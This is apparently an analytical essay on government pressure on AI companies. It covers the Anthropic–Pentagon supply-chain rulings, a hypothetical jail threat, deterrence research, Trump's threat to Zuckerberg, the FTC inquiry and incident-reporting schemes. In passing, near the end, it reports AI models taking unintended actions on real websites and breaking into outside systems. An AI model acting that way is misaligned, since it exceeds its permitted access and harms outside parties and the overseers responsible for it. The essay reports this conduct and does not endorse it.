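Lin reasoned that Anthropic's public arguments about military AI were protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. She based the last point on Hegseth's post, which attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo, which complained of its hostility in the press. Under *Hartman*, the government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, and Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic's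 restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and praised its work. The first mention of a supply-chain risk came after the argument had become public.

The government said the dispute was only a business negotiation and involved no speech. Lin rejected this, citing *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat pressure on business relationships as unrelated to speech. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the procurement law he used, and that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep Anthropic as a supplier.

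Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin undervalued the military's need for certainty. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates real uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why a company that sells boots to the Pentagon should be unable to use Claude for its payroll.

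The government did better in a second case. The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a broader law from 2018, and challenges to that designation go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It contrasted a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

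Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages of the opinion. The law Lin applied covers sabotage by an "adversary", but the 2018 law covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority decided that "any person" includes a supplier with "noble intentions" that shapes its model's behaviour through training. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

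The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law required deception or subversion. She wrote that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

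The two courts disagree about the government's motive, and the evidence partly supports each. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any such punishment, and the Pentagon acted within days of his refusal, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view that the contract caused the break. But when a negotiation fails, the customer normally just buys from someone else. The ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic and the insulting posts are much easier to explain if officials also wanted to punish the company for arguing in public.

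On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime. Lin's ruling against the other designation was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit issued its decision.

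*Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) criticises officials for attacking businesses on social media. That is a bad habit, but the posts by Trump and Hegseth were among Anthropic's best evidence. If they had made the same threats in a private call, Lin would have had much less evidence to rely on.

### Two versions of the jail warning

Trump's story could describe a lawful warning or an unconstitutional threat. Two invented versions show what the difference depends on.

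In the first, an employee sends the FBI emails showing that an executive has arranged to ship AI chips to China that night, knowing that the government has refused a licence to export them. A prosecutor reads the emails, concludes that there is probable cause for a conspiracy charge, and calls the executive to say that he will go to jail in the morning unless he stops the shipment. The executive cancels it, and the prosecutor decides not to bring charges.

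This call is probably lawful. The prosecutor could have sought a warrant, and under *Bordenkircher* threatening to seek one is no worse than seeking it. The prosecutor is demanding only that the person obey the law, which fits the exception in *Bantam Books*. Prosecutors also have wide discretion to show mercy, even where leniency toward someone who planned a serious crime may be questionable.

In the second version, the caller uses the same words, but the executive is about to publish test results showing that an AI system used by the government is unreliable. An official who dislikes the results has heard that the executive is "doing something bad with AI" but has no evidence of a crime. The executive gives in and cancels publication. The threat is unlawful under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*. It would still be unlawful if the official had found a real but unrelated tax offence and used it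 as leverage.

The law is less clear if the executive withdraws a lawful product instead of a report. Suppose officials threaten jail to keep a new model off the market, though it violates no law and they have no authority to ban it. The First Amendment protects the company only if releasing the model counts as speech. An appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be protected speech. But in May 2025, in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. If a model isn't speech, the company could argue that officials were punishing it without any legal basis, though that argument would be easier to make against a formal ban than against a threat made by phone.

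To tell which version is closer to what happened, we would need to know what evidence officials had when they made the call. Evidence found later would not show that the caller had a basis for the threat. We would also need to know what the caller told the executive to do. In the first version, the caller demands nothing more once the crime stops. Trump's claim that the executive "totally changed everything" sounds like more than cancelling one shipment, but he may have been exaggerating.

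Who made the call matters less than these facts, but it is still useful evidence, because a prosecutor has probably compared the executive's conduct with a statute and a political aide probably hasn't. Even so, an aide could pass on an accurate warning about a real crime, and a prosecutor could make an unlawful threat.

### The case for a private warning

A good private warning can be kinder and more effective than a prosecution because it can stop harm immediately and spares people who have done nothing wrong. When the DOJ indicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 for obstructing an investigation, the firm collapsed and tens of thousands of employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction three years later, too late to help them. An AI company might survive an indictment better, but investors and customers could still leave before a trial. If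 the problem is a dangerous flaw in a model, criminals might also learn from a public charge where to look for it.

This defence depends on the caller being right about the law and honest about the purpose, but the call works just as well when the caller is wrong or dishonest. An executive who hears "tomorrow morning you are going to jail" cannot inspect the evidence that night, and even an innocent one may decide it is safer to give in. If the executive does give in, nobody reviews the threat the way a judge would have to review an arrest.

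Officials could answer much of this objection without giving up the speed of a call. A prosecutor could speak to the executive's lawyer, name the statute, describe the conduct that has to stop, and put a note of the conversation in the case file. These steps would take perhaps ten minutes longer. A prosecutor trying to stop an illegal shipment would lose nothing by following them, but an official trying to suppress a critical report could not do so, because there would be no statute to name.

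## Whether fear of prosecution changes how companies behave

Trump told the story of the jail warning to show that threats work. He said that after somebody called, the executive "totally changed everything". This is weak evidence that the call caused the change. Officials step in when a company's behaviour looks worst, and some companies would soon have corrected themselves anyway because an employee had complained or a customer had noticed. Trump also didn't say that anyone checked the change, and an executive threatened with jail has a reason to promise more than the company will do.

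Researchers have better evidence than this on when fear of punishment changes behaviour, and some of it is about companies.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people decide whether to break a rule much as they decide whether to take any other risk. In the simplest version, a penalty deters a person if its size multiplied by the probability of suffering it is larger than the gain from breaking the rule.

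The table compares a rare threat of jail with routine inspection for a hypothetical executive who can make $5 million by releasing a model before its safety tests are finished. All the numbers are invented. The $200 million is what this executive would give up to avoid prison.

| | Rare threat of jail | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the penalty | 1% | 60% |
| Size of the penalty | $200 million | $10 million in lost pay |
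| Expected cost | $2 million | $6 million |
| Gain from skipping the tests | $5 million | $5 million |
| What the executive does | Skips the tests | Finishes the tests |

Inspection deters such releases here with a penalty one-twentieth as severe as jail. The threat of jail would deter them too if its probability rose above 2.5%, but officials would need a way to detect more than one in 40 of them and prove a crime each time.

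The table assumes the strongest version of the threat, in which an executive who gets caught goes to jail. The executive in Trump's story stopped and, as far as anyone knows, stayed free. If officials always call first and let people off when they comply, the penalty for a first offence is close to zero. An executive who knows this can skip the tests and complete them only if officials call.

Jail has an advantage over most regulatory penalties because an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to anyone else. When a company pays a fine, the money comes from its shareholders, and the executive who made the decision may lose very little. This is a good argument for making executives personally liable, but the penalty still has to be likely enough to affect their decisions.

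We can't tell from Becker's model alone, without evidence about how people respond, whether to make penalties more likely or more severe. Doubling the probability of a penalty raises the expected penalty as much as doubling its size, and for people who dislike risk, doubling the size deters more.

### Certainty and severity

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed that evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), covering studies of policing, prison sentences and people's beliefs about their chances of arrest. He concluded that a higher chance of being caught deters crime much more effectively than a harsher punishment, and that making long sentences even longer deters little additional crime.

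In Florida, David Lee and Justin McCrary found that young offenders' crime rate barely fell when they turned 18 and began to face much longer sentences in adult courts. In Buenos Aires, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions after the bombing of a Jewish centre in 1994. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts on the guarded blocks fell by about three-quarters, although the punishment for car theft had not changed. They found no appreciable effect even a couple of blocks away.

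The research on corporate crime is thinner, but it gives little support to the idea that severe punishments frighten executives more than they frighten teenagers and car thieves. The idea may still be true, because the head of an AI company has lawyers to explain the penalties and a great deal to lose.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of policies meant to deter corporate crime. The researchers sorted the policies into laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Used alone, only regulatory policies significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. The researchers suggest that regular inspections may have a substantial effect if regulators also cooperate with the industry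 or educate it.

A threat of jail counts as punishment, which had no significant effect on companies when used alone. Punishment may still have an effect that is too small or too variable for the available studies to detect. It may also be part of why combining it with other measures works.

These results need some caution, because the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has only "low" confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues. It has "high" confidence in an earlier review that the same four researchers wrote with two others, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. Perhaps the earlier review was graded higher because it had 105 pages in which to explain its methods. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised the later review as "diligent and systematic" but noted that the studies behind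 it had limits for most of its tests. Braithwaite is not a neutral judge, because he helped develop the approach that the review recommends, "responsive regulation", in which officials begin with persuasion and warnings and turn to harsher penalties only when a company won't cooperate.

That sounds rather like Trump's phone call, but Braithwaite's regulator deals with the company regularly, so it can see whether a warning has worked and impose a heavier penalty if it hasn't.

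In a newer experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. The factories complied only slightly better, which complicates the case for inspection. The extra inspections were random and found fewer of the worst polluters than the visits the regulator chose to make.

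This is probably the best evidence for Trump's approach, because it suggests that officials can do more with targeted inspections than by inspecting everyone, and they can learn from a good tip where to look. But the regulator in Gujarat could use its judgement well partly because it had been visiting these factories for years, and Trump's officials have no comparable experience inside AI companies.

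### What a secret warning teaches other companies

Criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, the effect of a punishment on the person who receives it, from general deterrence, its effect on everyone else. A warning made in a secret call can deter the company that receives it, but not other companies while the call remains secret.

Publicity about fines can strongly affect how other companies behave. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, began issuing press releases about employers that it fined more than a cutoff amount, usually about $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared cases just above the cutoff with otherwise very similar cases just below it. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculated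 that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

Trump's defenders can reply that the jail warning is no longer secret. He described it on national television, so AI executives now know that such a call is possible. The industry is also small and its leaders know each other, so some of them may have heard who received the call and why.

The broadcast may well have made executives more nervous, but it was less specific than OSHA's press releases, which named the employer, the hazard and the fine so that other employers could check their own machines for the same fault. AI executives who watched *60 Minutes* learned only that "something bad with AI" can lead to a threat of jail, and that the executive who gave in was apparently never charged.

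A vague threat can still make people careful. Richard Craswell and John Calfee, in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), showed that people who are unsure what the law allows may take either too much care or too little. A cautious company might respond to Trump's story by testing its models more thoroughly. It might also try to protect itself by staying on good terms with the president, which costs less but doesn't make its models safer.

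### Trump's threat to jail Mark Zuckerberg

Meta's chief executive is the obvious case to study, because Trump threatened in print to imprison him and Meta later made changes that Trump wanted.

In 2020 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave more than $400 million to help local offices run the election during the pandemic. The donations were legal, but Trump blamed them in part for his defeat. In his book *Save America*, published in September 2024, he wrote that he was watching Zuckerberg closely and that "if he does anything illegal this time" Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison. ABC News' *New Trump book defends 2018 Putin meeting* quoted the passage a few days before the book came out.

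On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it was replacing its outside fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users. It also lifted some restrictions on posts about immigration and gender, and said it would move its content moderation team from California to Texas. Conservatives had long asked for such changes (Chan, Ortutay and Riccardi, 2025, *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes*).

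That day a CNN reporter asked Trump whether his past threats had prompted Zuckerberg's decision. According to PolitiFact, Trump said, "Probably, yeah."

Trump's answer is a guess about another man's reasons, by someone who enjoys being feared. The sequence fits his guess, but several other things happened between the threat and the announcement:

- Trump won the election. The New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald says that his victory set off the changes. Zuckerberg visited him at his Florida club, Mar-a-Lago, that November and then asked a small team to carry out his goals within weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).
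- Meta was about to go on trial. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was suing to break up the company, and Zuckerberg was expected to be among the first witnesses. Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, said it was natural for companies in that position to seek "some type of sweetheart deal", as OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025) reports.
- Brendan Carr, whom Trump had chosen to run the Federal Communications Commission, threatened Meta's legal protection for what its users post if it kept fact-checking in ways he disliked. Masnick (2025), in *Rogan Misses The Mark*, argues that this threat and the threat of prison drove the change.

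Zuckerberg gave a different explanation. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Biden administration officials had shouted and cursed at his staff and threatened "repercussions" over posts about Covid-19 vaccines. He said he had come to see Meta's fact-checking as "something out of 1984" that was destroying trust, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg on Rogan* (2025). Worcester (2025) reports that he also played down the timing, saying he avoids changing content rules during an election.

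This is probably partly true. Zuckerberg had complained to Congress about the Biden administration's pressure in August 2024, the same week the passage from Trump's book became public. But if he had simply concluded that fact-checking was a mistake, it is odd that Meta ended it only in the United States and kept its fact-checkers in more than 100 other countries. Meta executives also told Trump's officials about the change in advance, according to *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*. Both facts suggest that the change, or at least its timing, was a response to American politics.

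It is harder to say that the threat of prison in particular changed Meta's behavior. One test is to compare Meta with companies whose leaders Trump had not threatened to jail. Chan and colleagues report that Amazon, like Meta, gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and announced a documentary about Melania Trump. Disney's ABC News agreed to pay $15 million towards his presidential library to settle a libel suit. The comparison is rough because these companies had their own reasons to worry about Trump, but it suggests that Meta would have tried to please the new president even without the passage in his book.

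The election and the threat are also difficult to separate. Trump could not have carried out a threat of prison if he had lost. His win raised the probability in Becker's formula, so in November Zuckerberg's lawyers had to consider a threat that he could have ignored in September. Zuckerberg also had something to gain. Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far* describes the benefits of the new relationship a year after reports of the threat.

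Trump threatened Zuckerberg over election donations, but Meta changed its rules on speech. Fear of the book can't explain Zuckerberg's decision to stop the donations, because his spokesman had called them a one-off in 2022 and Zuckerberg had told Congress that August that he did not plan to repeat them. If fear did influence Meta, it led the company to look for something that would please Trump. An AI executive threatened with jail could also have "changed everything" to please him without making any model safer.

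Some Republicans doubted that the changes would last. Senator Mike Lee of Utah asked whether anyone could assume that Zuckerberg would not "return to his old tricks". His doubt was reasonable, because a company that changes its policy out of fear of one president has a reason to change it back under the next. The changes also did not end the FTC's case against Meta, which went to trial in April 2025. Meta won in court that November.

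### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is a more ordinary kind of government pressure. In mid-October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the commission sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

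The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can't jail anyone. Yet Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Nobody outside the government knows whether the jail warning changed the design of any model.

Anthropic's statement is a prediction, though, and companies preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was, tend to list every possible risk so that investors can't complain later. The statement shows that the company took the inquiry seriously. To conclude that fear of prosecution changed its behavior, we would need to see an actual change and some reason to think the company would not have made it anyway.

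The one change that might be attributed to fear of prosecution has another plausible explanation. Anthropic announced on 9 October, months after the inquiry began, that it had cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet. Its models' latest unintended actions on real websites were reason enough to do that. Earlier incidents of the same kind had helped to attract the regulators, so the same problem could have led to both the inquiry and the change.

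A comparison with other companies would help, but the FTC has made one difficult by sending demands to people at several of them. The clearest evidence would be a change the commission required in a formal order. These orders are public, commonly last 20 years, and often make the company pay for regular outside assessments, so people could check the change long after the officials who demanded it had left.

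Formal orders can fail too. Facebook, as Meta was then called, accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the commission's charge that it had broken that order. The payment was a record, but it was less than a tenth of the company's revenue for the previous year, and Facebook's share price rose when news of the deal came out. This fits Becker's argument, since a company has little reason to obey even a formal order if breaking it earns more than the penalty costs.

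### Whether fear of jail keeps incidents hidden

If fear of jail makes people keep quiet about incidents, threats could leave officials knowing less about the dangers they want to prevent. Trump's story began with a tip, and much of what the public knows about the AI models that broke into outside systems in 2026 comes from the companies' own disclosures.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

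The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the scheme in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes the names and circulates the lessons. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If it learns of an unintentional violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The scheme has received about two million reports.

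Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better engines, radar and training also contributed, so we can't credit the reports with all of the improvement. The effect of protection on reporting is easier to see in Denmark, which in 2001 gave aviation staff immunity for most mistakes they reported. It also made reporting compulsory and threatened to punish people who failed to report. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic control service, found that controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Immunity and fear of punishment therefore both contributed to the increase.

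Fear of prosecution can lead people to hide a mistake if the mistake itself is punished, or to report it if concealment is punished. Aviation regulators punish concealment and deliberate violations but are lenient about honest errors that people report. This works only if people can tell in advance how their conduct will be treated. AI executives cannot tell from Trump's story, because he said his officials threatened someone with jail even though he doubted that the person had acted maliciously.

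The evidence from AI companies is limited but mildly encouraging. Anthropic kept disclosing incidents in October, after the FTC's inquiry had begun. But the FTC can't jail its executives, and a company may speak more freely about a problem that its competitors share. The lawyers who approved those disclosures might not approve them the week after someone threatened their chief executive with jail.

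The rules for AI already contain parts of aviation's approach. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It exempts the reports from public records requests, which should make companies more candid. Since May 2025, the Justice Department's policy has been to decline to prosecute companies that promptly confess to a crime, cooperate and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The policy doesn't protect executives, so a chief executive who fears jail may oppose a confession that would be good for everyone else at the company.

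Employees need protection too, and what they have is incomplete. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks and provides for an anonymous internal channel, but the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors, and engineers who notice a problem while working on something else, may not qualify. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

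Federal law protects people who report securities fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay them between 10% and 30% of the penalties in large cases. That helps an employee who can show that the company lied to investors, but it does little for one who thinks a model is dangerous when the company has broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI staff who report serious dangers as well as crimes.

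Employees at AI companies have had reason to worry about speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox revealed it.

A threatening phone call could make an informant's position worse. If officials describe the suspected conduct to the executive, and only five people at the company knew about it, the executive has few people to suspect. A prosecutor who opened a normal investigation could hide the source by requesting documents from several departments, but an official who calls the same evening has no time to do that.
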